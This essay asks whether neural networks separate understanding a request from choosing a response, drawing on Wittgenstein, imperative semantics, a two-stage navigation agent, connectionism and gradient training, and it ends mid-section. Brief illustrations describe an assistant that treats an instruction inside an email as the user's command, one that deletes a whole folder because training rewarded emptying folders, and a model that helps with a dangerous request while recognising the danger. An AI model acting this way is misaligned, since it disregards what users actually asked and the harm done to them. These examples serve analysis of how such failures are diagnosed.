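# Whether understanding a request and choosing a response are separate in neural networks

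## What it is to understand a request, and what it is to choose a response

In everyday speech, we distinguish between interpreting a request and responding to it. Suppose a customer asks for coffee and the waiter brings tea. The waiter may have misheard, or he may have heard correctly but known that the coffee had run out. A customer who wants coffee tomorrow has reason to care which explanation is true.

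People disagree about whether this distinction applies to neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, whereas in older software a programmer would have written rules. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks. Training adjusts their weights based on the outputs they produce, and developers build no part specifically to work out what a request means. Some people conclude that understanding and responding are not two separate things in these models (the dissolution argument). Others think that training can produce a separate understanding that nobody designed, and that experiments can find it.

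Understanding a request means grasping what would count as complying with it, and choosing a response means deciding what to do given that understanding. A network's *reading* is its interpretation of a request, if it has such a state. Its *response policy* is the mapping from a request, as read, to what the network does about it.

### What would count as complying

The definition of understanding draws on a standard account of what orders and requests mean. An assertion succeeds when it is true, while an imperative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains, succeeds when the world comes to conform to it. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, builds a formal theory on a similar basis, in which an imperative's meaning lies in the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. For Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, the content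 of an imperative clause is its realization conditions, roughly what it would take to carry it out.

These are theories of sentences, and a further step is needed to explain what a hearer understands. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the possibility, as a question, that understanding an order means "knowing what it is like for it to have been carried out". Elsewhere in the book, he questions the idea that an inner act of understanding has to fill a gap between an order and its execution. If I want someone to raise his arm, I can raise mine to show him, but he still has to know that he is to copy the movement. Pointing at him and nodding only adds more signs for him to understand. It is therefore wiser to leave a special inner event out of the definition of "grasp", which can mean whatever enables the hearer to tell compliance from non-compliance.

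The request also determines what counts as complying with it, whatever effect it has on the person who hears it. Wittgenstein imagines someone who was told to bring a yellow flower and who justifies his choice by saying that this one gave him a feeling of satisfaction. His feeling doesn't show that he followed the order, which was to bring a yellow flower. This distinction matters for systems whose training rewards pleasing answers, because an answer that pleases the user usually fulfills the request, but not always.

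Understanding a request takes more than identifying its topic. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" to separate content from force. All three share the proposition that the door is shut, but they differ in whether the speaker is asking, ordering or asserting. A hearer who gathers that "Shut the door!" concerns a shut door, but misses that he is to shut it, has not understood the order. The literal meaning is not always enough either. "Can you pass the salt?" is in form a question about ability, but a dinner guest who answers "yes" and goes on eating either has misread it or is joking.

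Andreas Dorschel objected in 1989 to accounts of understanding that consider only conditions of compliance. According to the Agent Communications Vault's summary of his paper *What is it to Understand a Directive Speech Act?*, he held that the hearer must also recognise the speaker's claim to be in a position to give directions. The definition can include this requirement. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains the line "forward this to all staff". An assistant that treats the line as the user's instruction has misread the situation, even if it understands what forwarding would involve. But recognising a claim to authority is different from accepting it, and accepting it is part of choosing a response.

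That choice need not involve deliberation, since habit or reflex can also settle what to do. The options include asking for clarification or doing half of the job. Speech act theory draws the same boundary from the speaker's side. I can urge you to shut the door by saying that I urge you to, but I cannot persuade you that way, because persuasion depends on how you respond.

### A soldier, a storeman and a thermostat

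A sergeant orders a soldier to burn a bridge, and the soldier leaves it standing. By these definitions, the soldier has read the order correctly but chosen a non-compliant response. There is usually evidence that he understood the order. He can report it to a superior, or say what he would have needed to carry it out. He might even burn a nearby haystack so that the sergeant sees smoke and thinks he obeyed, which he could hardly do without knowing what burning the bridge would have looked like.

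Suppose a quartermaster asks for fifteen blankets, and a storeman mishears the number as fifty and brings fifty. He has misunderstood the request, but his response policy is obedient. Someone who only counted the blankets could not distinguish him from a storeman who heard "fifteen" and brought fifty out of spite. Repeating the order slowly would reveal the difference, because the obedient storeman would take thirty-five blankets back.

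Success is no better as evidence of understanding or obedience. If the spiteful colleague mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and decides to bring far too few, he may bring fifteen. He then fulfills the order without having understood or obeyed it. Wittgenstein contrasts "I am leaving the room because you tell me to" with the same sentence ending "but not because you tell me to". An observer would see the same thing in both cases.

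When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the boiler runs until the room is at 20 degrees, so there is something like a request, a condition of compliance and a response. There are also separate faults, since the dial can slip, so that a setting of 20 produces a room at 18, or the switch can stick, and a technician can tell which has happened. Yet nobody would say that a thermostat with a slipped dial has misunderstood. The thermostat has a state between request and response, but that state seems to fall short of understanding because it can affect only the switch. The soldier can use his understanding of his order to obey it, report it, pretend to obey it, postpone it and much else.

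This suggests that to grasp a request is to be in a state that carries what was requested and that more than one response could draw on. On this definition, understanding is a matter of degree. A newer thermostat uses one stored number to control the heating, show its setting on a phone, and send an alert when the boiler cannot keep up, and we need not insist on an exact point at which understanding begins. Wittgenstein observes that, for some purposes, we can regard even a person's learning German as adjusting a mechanism to respond to a certain kind of influence. It may then not matter to us whether a man learned the language or was born reacting to German sentences as he does. Both the thermostat and the German speaker react reliably to signs, so reliable reaction alone cannot establish that the signs are understood.

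### Building the two apart

Some machines separate understanding a request from choosing a response because an engineer designed them that way. A *comprehension stage* is a part of a system that works out what a request means before, and independently of, the choice of response. A historical example is the instruction-following system in *Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction* (Misra, Bennett and colleagues, 2018). In LANI, one of its two test settings, an agent moves around a simulated fenced field with 6 to 13 landmarks and receives written instructions such as "turn left and go to the red oil drum".

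The agent first turns a full circle and takes in a panorama. One network receives the instruction and the panorama and gives every region of the picture a probability of being the place the instruction refers to. The system picks the most probable region and converts it into a location. A second network then steers there, choosing at each step to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Its inputs tell it where the goal lies in the current view, or that the goal is out of sight. It never receives the instruction. Slightly simplified, the probability of an action is

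*P*(action | instruction, views) = Σ *P*(goal | instruction, panorama) × *P*(action | goal, views)

where the sum runs over possible goals. (In practice the system puts all the weight on one goal, so the sum has a single term.) The instruction appears in the goal factor and nowhere in the action factor, and that absence is the whole separation.

The goal is a marked spot on a picture, so a user can check it before the agent moves, and an experimenter can replace it. Using its own predicted goals, the system completed 35.72% of LANI tasks on the development data, against 31.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. When Misra and colleagues gave the action network the correct goal, completion rose to 94.60%. The action network could therefore nearly always reach the right place when given it, and most of the failures came from picking the wrong place. They caution that much of this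 gain probably comes from removing ambiguity that their automatic scoring handles badly, and human followers scored only 63% on a sample of the same tasks. The goal network also has to find the oil drum in the image, so some of its errors will be visual and have nothing to do with language.

Their other setting, CHAI, consists of household chores in a simulated house. Substituting the correct goals for the system's own barely helped there, because the system had not learned to do the chores. It scored 37.53% on handling objects with its own goals, the same as an agent that stops immediately, and 41.07% with the correct ones. Improving language understanding would therefore have been worthwhile, at least in part, in LANI but not in CHAI.

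Because the two stages were cleanly separated, the action network missed part of what some instructions asked for. Of 200 LANI instructions that the researchers sampled, 94 constrained the route as well as the destination, for example by asking the agent to pass a house on a particular side. A single location cannot represent such a constraint, so the action network had no way to follow it. By Fine's standard, on which the meaning lies in the complying actions, the goal stage captured only part of what these requests meant. Misra and colleagues suggest that giving the action stage access to the instruction might solve the problem. That would help with routes, but the action stage could then do some of the interpreting, and the marked goal would no longer be a complete record of how the system interpreted the request.

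### One network from request to output

The alternative design, already common in 2018, uses a single learned function to map an instruction and an observation to the next action. Today's language models follow it on a far larger scale. The left-hand side of the equation still applies, but the factors on the right no longer correspond to parts that anyone built. Training may have produced something like a goal inside the function, but the equation doesn't guarantee this or indicate where to look for it.

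When a language model receives a request, software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, typically several dozen, and each layer updates the vector at every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*.

At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state for "bank" reflects little more than the word itself. Further up, it can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money, because each layer has a step called *attention* that brings information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. The network computes how much to take from each, and in most current language models a token can draw only on those before it. The hidden state at the last token of a request can therefore carry information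 about the whole request. The model uses the top layer's vector at that position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

The weights that govern all this come from training, mostly in two phases. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The training procedure measures the error in each prediction and computes the *gradient* of that error, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. *Alignment training* then teaches the model which requests to fulfil or decline, and how. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, or they score its answers and adjust the weights to make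 high-scoring ones more likely.

In both phases, the error or reward is usually calculated from the model's output. Misra and colleagues trained their goal network against the correct location, so its misreadings were corrected directly. If a language model trained only on its outputs gives a wrong answer because it misread the request, the gradient still reaches the weights responsible for the misreading, but only through their effect on the answer.

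Researchers who look for a reading inside such a network rely mainly on two tools. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. They might collect a thousand requests, half for translations and half for summaries, record the hidden state at the last token of each, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe can also sort new requests, the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two kinds. But the network may not use that information, and the probe may be detecting something incidental, such as the word "translate".

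*Steering* tests whether a network uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden states while the network runs and watches what changes. A common choice is the difference between two averages, such as the average hidden state for translation requests minus the average for summary requests. If the model now answers a summary request with a translation, the added vector had a causal effect. The vector may have led the model to interpret the request as one for a translation, or it may have pushed the output towards a foreign language without changing that interpretation. The outputs could look the same in both cases.

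### Why it matters which one went wrong

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to delete the drafts in a folder and keep the final version, and the assistant deletes everything. It may have mistaken an older file for the final version. If so, it would help to give a more explicit instruction, to train the assistant on more requests of this kind, or to have it state which file it means to keep before deleting anything. Stating the file is the verbal equivalent of Misra and colleagues' marked goal.

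Or perhaps the assistant understood which file the user meant, but its training had rewarded it for emptying folders. Rewording the instruction would then achieve little. Having the assistant name the file before acting would be worse than no check, because it may name the correct file and reassure the user. Developers need to change what training rewards, and until they do, it is sensible to limit which files the assistant can delete. The same problem arises when a model helps with a dangerous request. It may have failed to recognise the danger, or recognised it and helped anyway. A developer who wrongly assumes the first will put effort into teaching the model to recognise a danger it already recognises.

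Both diagnoses assume that the assistant interpreted the request, rightly or wrongly, and that this interpretation was separate from what it did next. Nobody doubts this of the soldier, and for the two-stage agent we can check by looking at the picture. The assumption needs defending for a network that developers trained only to map requests to outputs, because if the dissolution argument is right, "it misread" and "it read correctly and did otherwise" describe the same fault.

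## The argument that reading and response are one thing

Consider a language model that translates when a user asks for a translation and summarises when a user asks for a summary. Its hidden states probably contain a pattern that appears with the first kind of request and not with the second. A supporter of the dissolution argument would object to calling this pattern the model's reading of the request. They would argue that training produced the pattern only because it led the model to translate, and would ask why it should be taken to represent "the user wants a translation" and not simply "translate".

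Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The network has no comprehension stage.
2. Training on outputs formed the network's internal states.
3. If training forms a state to serve an output, that output fixes the state's content.
4. If the response fixes a state's content, the state cannot be a reading independent of the response.

Therefore the network has no reading distinct from its response policy, and the distinction fails.

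*Content* here means what a state represents, and hence what would make it accurate or inaccurate. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, though philosophers have defended claims similar to several of its steps. The argument doesn't apply to every machine. For example, it doesn't apply to Misra and colleagues' navigation agent, because they trained its comprehension stage against correct locations rather than the agent's movements.

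### Four meanings of "no distinction"

People who accept the conclusion may mean different things by it. The weakest version is that the network has no separate part for comprehension, no group of layers or weights that an engineer could replace as Misra and colleagues replaced their agent's goals. Premise 1 alone is enough to establish this, but a single part could still do both jobs, understanding the request and choosing the response.

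Someone might mean instead that the network holds no separate information, so that its hidden states carry nothing about the request beyond what settles the response. Suppose a model declines to give out a stranger's home address and also declines to give out his medical records, using the same sentence both times. If nothing in its hidden states distinguishes the two requests, it has kept no record of what the user wanted, only that it should decline. Premise 2 makes this outcome possible without making it certain. To get there we would have to add that training on outputs discards whatever the outputs do not need. Premises 3 and 4 can't help, because they concern what a state represents, and a state can carry information that it does not represent. (Wet pavements carry information about rain.)

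A bolder claim is that there is no fact of the matter. Even if an investigator knew every weight and every hidden state of the assistant that emptied the folder, the question of whether it misread the instruction would have no answer. This conclusion needs premises 2, 3 and 4 together, but not premise 1. If someone rebuilt Misra and colleagues' agent and trained its two networks jointly, rewarding only journeys that ended in the right place, the goal network might come to mark a spot two metres to the left of every landmark, while the action network learned to correct for it. The agent would clearly have a separate goal stage. A supporter of premise 3 could still hold that the journey determines what the mark means, and the rest of the argument would still follow.

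The remaining possibility is that the distinction has no explanatory use, so that even if there is a fact about how the network read a request, knowing it would not help anyone predict or repair the network's behaviour. If there is no such fact, this follows fairly directly, although people sometimes find a fiction useful. If there is one, the four premises do not establish that it is useless. Someone would also have to show that a description of what the network does with each input predicts as much as one that also mentions how it read the input. This is clearly false of the obedient storeman, since knowing that he misheard lets us predict that he will take the surplus blankets back. Whether it is true of networks has to be checked case by case.

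### Wittgenstein's pupil

The idea that understanding has to be a separate step is older than neural networks, and so are doubts about it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the thought that there is "a gulf between an order and its execution", which the act of understanding has to fill. He puts the thought in quotation marks because he is examining it, not endorsing it. An interpretation helps no more than the pointing and nodding did in his example of the raised arm. It can also be taken in more than one way, so he says it "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

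The case closest to the dissolution argument is Wittgenstein's pupil, who learns to continue series of numbers. He does well on exercises and tests up to 1000. When his teacher has him continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that we might say this pupil naturally takes the order as we would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 after that.

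Our evidence that the pupil read the order in this odd way is mostly the numbers he wrote. His training fits the usual rule and the odd rule equally well, so we can't tell from it which one he had in mind at 998. A supporter of the dissolution argument could say that the "odd reading" is just his odd response under another name, and that the same is true of any reading we attribute to a network to explain what it does outside the range of its training.

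Wittgenstein makes a weaker claim. He imagines someone asking whether I must understand an order before I can act on it, and someone answering, "Certainly, otherwise you wouldn't know what you had to do!" He then asks whether there isn't a further jump from knowing to doing. If something has to fill the gap between an order and the action, an act of understanding leaves another gap between itself and the action. He proposes instead that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do. It also depends on custom, so there could not have been only one occasion in history on which someone gave or understood an order.

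The argument still allows for a difference between misunderstanding a request and doing the wrong thing. Wittgenstein describes an absent-minded man who hears "Right turn!", turns left, clutches his forehead, says "Oh! right turn" and turns right. Wittgenstein asks what has struck the man, and whether it was an interpretation. We don't need an answer to tell that the left turn was a slip and not defiance. We can tell from what the man does next, given that he lives among people who turn right when told to.

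Wittgenstein also resists the idea that the effect of an order is its meaning. If someone says "Milk me sugar" and the hearer stares and gapes, the speaker has not ordered him to stare and gape, even if that was the effect the speaker wanted. Wittgenstein also asks whether "Come to me" would stop seeming like a sentence if somebody showed, step by step, how the words act on a hearer until his leg muscles contract. Presumably it would not. By the same reasoning, a complete causal account of how a request produces a response in a network would not rule out that the network understood the request, though it would not show that it did.

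### Sixteen statements in one small network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if neural networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Eliminativism about something is the view that it does not exist, as people came to think about witches.

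Their reason was that everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time and that one can affect behavior while another does not. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would take her to her office. We assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there today, even if the other would have done so anyway. We make the same assumption when we ask which of two faults caused the folder to be emptied.

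Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 simple statements were true. It learned to give a high output for "Dogs have fur" and a low one for "Fish have legs". They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of these differences could be identified as the added fact, as a new item in a list could be. Many weights and hidden units took part in each judgment, and each of them also helped to judge many other statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of one particular statement had played a causal role.

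That is the claim that there is no fact of the matter. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that belief has no explanatory use in a theory of networks. Psychologists generalise about everyone who believes that dogs have fur. One could train indefinitely many networks to store this fact, but in their view these networks would share nothing that the theory could describe and generalise about.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their case would be seriously undermined if a network turned out to store its facts discretely in some inconspicuous way. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues replied that critics had to show that such a discovery was likely, which was reasonable in 1990. Probing and steering are, in effect, attempts to show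 this. Because the argument rested partly on nobody having found a discrete encoding, its conclusion has to be open to revision when people look harder.

Another of their replies does not carry over from beliefs to readings. Critics had suggested that the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of activity across the four hidden units when the network receives that statement (21, 75, 73 and 12 in the first network). Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity is gone as soon as the input changes. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. But a reading of a request only has to exist while the system is dealing with the request, and a passing pattern of activity can do that. So someone who wants to dissolve readings can't just cite the 1990 argument and needs another reason to deny that the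 pattern is a reading. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to supply one.

The 1990 argument is also hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that arguments for eliminativism presuppose that everyday psychology is a theory, whose posits could turn out not to exist. Wittgenstein thought it quite misleading, at least in some cases, to treat "Now I know how to go on" as a description of a mental state. He compared it to a signal, and we judge whether someone used it rightly by what he goes on to do. If that is how we talk about understanding, failing to find a discrete state inside a pupil or a network does not refute anything we said.

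### Taking the filling out of the sandwich

In *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, the philosopher Susan Hurley gave the name "classical sandwich" to the view that perception is the mind's input, action is its output, and cognition lies between them. A comprehension stage would be part of that cognition. *Self emerges from the myths*, a Times Higher Education review of her 1998 book *Consciousness in Action*, illustrates the view with an everyday scene. The inputs to the narrator's mind are the sight of a ball and a boy and the sound of breaking glass, and the outputs are his ducking and boxing the boy's ears. According to the review, Hurley thought it a mistake to equate the difference between what a person perceives and what he does with the difference between causal inputs and outputs inside him.

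Robots can work without a planning stage between sensing and acting. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, regarded the sandwich model, which includes that stage, as a set of vertical layers that keep sensing and acting apart. LibreTexts' *Horizontal Layers of Control* explains that he replaced them with a hierarchy of horizontal layers, each of which connects sensing directly to acting. One layer might stop the robot from bumping into things while another sends it exploring, and neither would give a planner a finished description of the room.

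Hurley's own model concerns how people understand one another's actions. An organism that controls its movements well can predict their effects. She proposed that the same circuitry, run in reverse, can take an observed movement and simulate what would have caused it. This would make the observer copy the movement unless the output were held back, in which case the circuitry could still supply information about what the other person is doing. The same mechanism would then serve both acting and understanding. She offered this as an account of how such understanding is possible, and left open whether brains work this way.

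Although this makes premise 1 of the dissolution argument true of much more than language models, Hurley kept the distinction between perceiving and acting. She wanted to show how it could be mapped onto processes that the two share, and she insisted that the processes that make a person's abilities possible need not have the same structure as a description of the person. She claimed only that horizontal layers could do significant parts of the work that the sandwich assigned to central cognition.

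Hurley's view of perception and action is stronger in one respect. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* separates her argument that sensory input and motor output depend on each other causally from her argument that perception and agency depend on each other essentially, so that a creature could not have perception without agency. But two things can depend on each other essentially and still be distinct. For example, a purchase requires a sale, but the buyer and the seller can make different mistakes.

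### Two jobs in the same two cells

A small example shows how little follows from the lack of a separate part. Give the storeman's job to a machine with two memory cells. Let *r* be the number of blankets that the machine takes the order to ask for, and *d* the number that it adds on its own account. The machine stores

first cell = *r* + *d*, second cell = *r* − *d*

and it delivers as many blankets as the first cell indicates. Neither cell holds the reading, and both cells change whenever the reading does.

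A machine that misreads an order for fifteen blankets as fifty and adds nothing has 50 in both cells. A machine that reads the order correctly and adds thirty-five has 50 in the first cell and −20 in the second. Both deliver fifty blankets, but half the sum of the cells is the reading, 50 for the first machine and 15 for the second, and half the difference is the number added. An engineer can repair either fault without introducing the other. Subtracting 35 from both cells corrects the misreading, and subtracting 35 from the first cell and adding 35 to the second removes the extra blankets. Steering a network is the same kind of operation on thousands of numbers.

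Someone might reply that *r* and *d* are only our labels, since the machine contains just two numbers, which we could combine in other ways. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the machine only delivers blankets, because only the first cell would then affect what it does, and training on deliveries would do nothing to keep the second cell accurate. The reply is much less persuasive if the machine can also answer the question "how many did he ask for?" by taking half the sum of the two cells. A second response then depends on the reading, so *r* marks a division in how the machine works as well as in how we describe it.

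Premise 1 is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody built a comprehension stage or that none exists, and only the first follows from how developers design language models. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained only on text, with no modules built in for anything but language, developed separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of cognition, somewhat like those in the brain. This shows that a division of labour can arise without anyone designing it, though these specialisations don't amount to a comprehension stage.

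Casto and colleagues write mainly about the human brain. They describe a core language system in the left side of the brain that processes all linguistic input first. They argue that this system reaches only a shallow understanding, an approximation of meaning based on how people use words. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about a woman walking her dog in the park. To understand deeply, which involves building a mental model of the situation, the brain has to export information from the language system to other systems, which also process things other than language. This matters here because part of the appeal of premise 1 is that we suppose a person has some faculty that takes in words and delivers their meaning, and that a network has nothing of the kind.

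The clearest evidence concerns thinking about other minds. A region towards the back of the right side of the brain responds both when people read about what a character believes and when they watch a silent film that calls for thinking about mental states. The evidence on movement is more disputed. In one well-known experiment, people who read "lick", "pick" or "kick" showed activity in or next to the areas that move the mouth, arm or leg, but researchers disagree about when this happens and whether understanding requires it. Casto and colleagues consider it plausible that a listener's goals affect how much the brain exports. For instance, a patient might process a doctor's explanation of a treatment more deeply after a diagnosis than before.

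If they are right, comprehension may extend beyond a single module even in people, and it may partly depend on what the hearer is going to do. They admit that strong evidence for export exists for very few systems, and that some studies have found none. Their proposal also includes a recognisable first stage of language processing, so it doesn't support the view that brains have no stages. But it does make it risky to infer a lack of understanding from the lack of a self-contained comprehension stage, since the soldier who refuses to burn the bridge understood the order and may have no such stage either.

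### What an eye is for

Premise 2 is broadly true of language models, but "outputs" can mean either predictions of text or responses to users. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in texts that people wrote. Some of those texts contain requests, followed by replies from people who complied, refused or misunderstood. Representing what was requested helps the model predict all of these replies. The model's own tendencies to fulfill or decline requests come largely from alignment training. So even if outputs do determine the content of the states they shape, much of that content formed before the outputs were responses to users. How much of it later training overwrites is an empirical question.

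The problem with premise 3 is that how a state came about does not settle what it represents. Natural selection favoured the heron's ancestors for catching fish, not for seeing as such. By the reasoning of premise 3, the states of the heron's eye should therefore mean something like "strike here". But what the heron sees depends on what is in front of it. It uses the same eye to land on a branch and to avoid a fox, and a well-fed heron still sees a fish that it leaves alone.

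Wittgenstein makes a similar point about signposts. He asks what a signpost has to do with his actions, and suggests that perhaps he has been trained to react to it in a particular way and now does so. He then objects that this gives only a causal connection, which explains how we came to go by the signpost but not what going by it consists in. Noe (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, gives the example of a boxer's left hook, which is just as effective however the boxer learned it. Noe uses the example to describe a view of perception that he opposes, on which seeing has no more to do with moving than the punch has to do with the training. One can accept what he says about the punch and still reject that view.

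A defender of premise 3 can weaken it by replacing "formed to serve an output" with "does nothing except serve that output". If the heron's eye drove one reflex and nothing else, it would be hard to say whether the eye's states meant "there is a fish" or "strike", and some philosophers would say they meant both. The weaker premise is plausible, and it explains why we are reluctant to say that a thermostat misunderstands. But it applies only to states with a single use, so the way a network was trained is no longer enough to show that the premise covers it.

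It is also partly right that how a representation is used helps to determine what it represents. The imagined agent marks a spot two metres to the left of each landmark, and we can tell only from the action network's behaviour that the mark stands for the landmark and not for the empty grass beside it. It doesn't follow that the mark means "walk there", because marking the blue drum when the instruction mentioned the red one is still a different fault from marking the right drum and getting stuck on the way.

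Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "the response" refers to. If it refers to the response a system gives on one occasion, and that response fixes the content of a state, then the state can never conflict with the response, and premise 4 is correct. If it refers to the way the system, or a whole community, generally responds, premise 4 is false. "Right turn!" means what it does because people regularly turn right on hearing it, yet the absent-minded man could turn left and know at once that he had gone wrong, because the order's meaning does not depend on any single turn. Premise 3 is believable only if it concerns the general pattern, since training adjusts weights over a vast number of examples and no single answer could give a state its content. The argument can therefore connect the two premises only by using "the response" to mean the general pattern in premise 3 and a single response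 in premise 4.

A supporter could try to repair the argument by denying that networks make slips, so that everything a network does counts as part of its general pattern. That would be a substantial claim, and it would be false of any network in which a state had the same effect on most requests but something else in the network overrode that effect at least once.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Experiments can look for a comprehension stage that nobody designed, and they can measure how much of a request remains in a network shaped by its outputs. Premises 3 and 4 are conceptual. They concern what gives a state its content and what makes a reading independent, so measurement alone could not establish either. The weakened form of premise 3 combines the philosophical question of whether a single use fixes a state's content with the empirical question of whether the network's states have only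 one use. Answering the second question requires examining the network's internal states.

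## How far training on outputs shapes what a network keeps of its input

Premise 2 of the dissolution argument is that training on outputs formed the network's internal states. How much of a request those states keep depends on which predictions are scored in training and what information those predictions require.

### From an error in the answer to the words of the request

Take one number *h* in the hidden state of a request token, and one weight *w* that helps to compute it. Let *L* be the loss, the measure of error, on a token of the answer. The model draws on *h* through attention when it predicts that token. A change in *w* therefore changes *h*, which changes the prediction, which changes *L*. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects:

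∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*h* × ∂*h*/∂*w*

Suppose the request is the number 2 and *w* is 0.5, so *h* = 0.5 × 2 = 1. The network multiplies *h* by another weight, *a* = 3, and outputs 3, but the correct answer is 4. If the loss is half the squared error, ∂*L*/∂*h* is (3 − 4) × 3 = −3 and ∂*h*/∂*w* is 2. Their product, the gradient ∂*L*/∂*w*, is −6, so raising *w* would lower the loss. If training raises *w* to 0.56, *h* becomes 1.12 and the output moves to 3.36.

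Training changed *h* because the answer depended on it, even though nobody had specified what *h* should be. The size of the change depended on *a*. If *a* had been 0, the gradient on *w* would also have been 0, however wrong the answer was.

In a real network, *h* is one of thousands of numbers, and it can affect an answer by many routes, such as through the tokens in between. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum over all these routes. Because a language model uses the same weights at every position in the text, the sum also has a term for every pair of positions *i* ≤ *j*, which measures how the weights, as used at position *i*, affect the loss at position *j*. When *i* = *j*, training changes a token's state to improve its own prediction of the next token. When *j* is later, training changes how the network processes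 the token at *i* to reduce the error at *j*, which is how mistakes in an answer alter the states of the request.

### Which tokens count towards the loss

When a network is pretrained on a request of five tokens followed by an answer of three, the loss covers all eight. Training therefore adjusts the network's state at the second token to help predict the third token, the rest of the request and the answer.

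In instruction tuning, a form of alignment training in which a model imitates example answers, developers commonly leave the request's tokens out of the loss. They still feed the request to the model, but they multiply the errors on those tokens by zero. Only the losses on the answer tokens can then alter the model's internal states at the request tokens, so training does not reward those states for helping to predict the rest of the request.

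The two regimes support premise 2 to different degrees. During pretraining, many of the outputs that shape a request's states are guesses about the user's next word, such as "door" or "window" after "open the", rather than replies. With a loss on answers only, every adjustment comes from the answer, as the dissolution argument requires. But instruction tuning starts from pretrained weights, and it does not push the network to remove states that don't hurt its answers.

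### Four requests and two buttons

An output can carry less information than the request that produced it. Suppose a network receives one of four equally likely requests: open the door, open the window, close the door, or close the window. Identifying the request takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the network can respond only by pressing a left button for "open" or a right button for "close", the correct button carries 1 bit, because it is one of two equally likely options.

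| Request | Correct button | Smallest adequate state | State that keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Left | 0 | 00 |
| Open the window | Left | 0 | 01 |
| Close the door | Right | 1 | 10 |
| Close the window | Right | 1 | 11 |

To always press the correct button, the network must produce different states for requests that need different buttons, but requests that need the same button can share a state. The smallest state that works therefore has two values, one for each button. A 1-bit state that recorded "door" or "window" would be the same size but useless, since the network would press the wrong button half the time.

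If a network with the smallest adequate state receives "open the window", its state is 0, the same as for "open the door". We can describe that state as "the user wants something opened" or as "press left", and nothing in the network makes either description more accurate. This is the strongest case for the dissolution argument, but it holds only when there is one kind of response. If a second task depended on the object, the state would need 2 bits.

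The network could equally well have the larger state. Suppose it holds two numbers, one for open or close and another for door or window, and computes the button from the first alone. It presses the correct button every time, so its loss is the same as the smaller network's. The weight from the door-or-window number to the button is 0, like *a* in the earlier example, so the gradient on that number is 0 too. Training on buttons would not have created the number, but if it was already there, the errors produce no gradient that would erase it.

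Pressures other than the loss on outputs might erase information that the output doesn't need. Many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step and so gradually shrinks any weight that does nothing useful. A network also has limited capacity. *LightMTP* (2026), which adds a training objective for tokens beyond the next one, reports that at the scale it tested, improving a model's anticipation of those tokens eventually makes its predictions of the next one worse. But in a large model, the weights that represent "window" are also used for thousands of other requests, so weight decay may not erase them. We can infer from a loss on outputs the minimum that a well-trained network has to keep, but we have to look inside the network to learn how much more it keeps.

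### Information that only later tokens need

When a language model produces a long answer, predicting one token may need information that predicting the previous token did not. Wu and colleagues asked whether models prepare for this by *pre-caching*, which means computing features at one position that are irrelevant to the current prediction but may be useful later. Their alternative hypothesis, *breadcrumbs*, is that the features that most help the current prediction are also the ones that later predictions need, so no special preparation is necessary.

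"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" used *myopic* training to test whether hidden states help with later tokens because the model prepares for them, or only because the same information helps predict the next token. When a myopic model runs, later tokens can still draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, but during training the errors on later tokens send no gradient back into those states. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. A large gap means a model has to prepare for later tokens to do well.

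The first experiment used a task where preparation should help. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number *x* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. The network has to output *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions if it is on. The sum is easy if the network computed each sine when the number arrived and now only has to add the results, but hard if it has to compute all ten sines at once.

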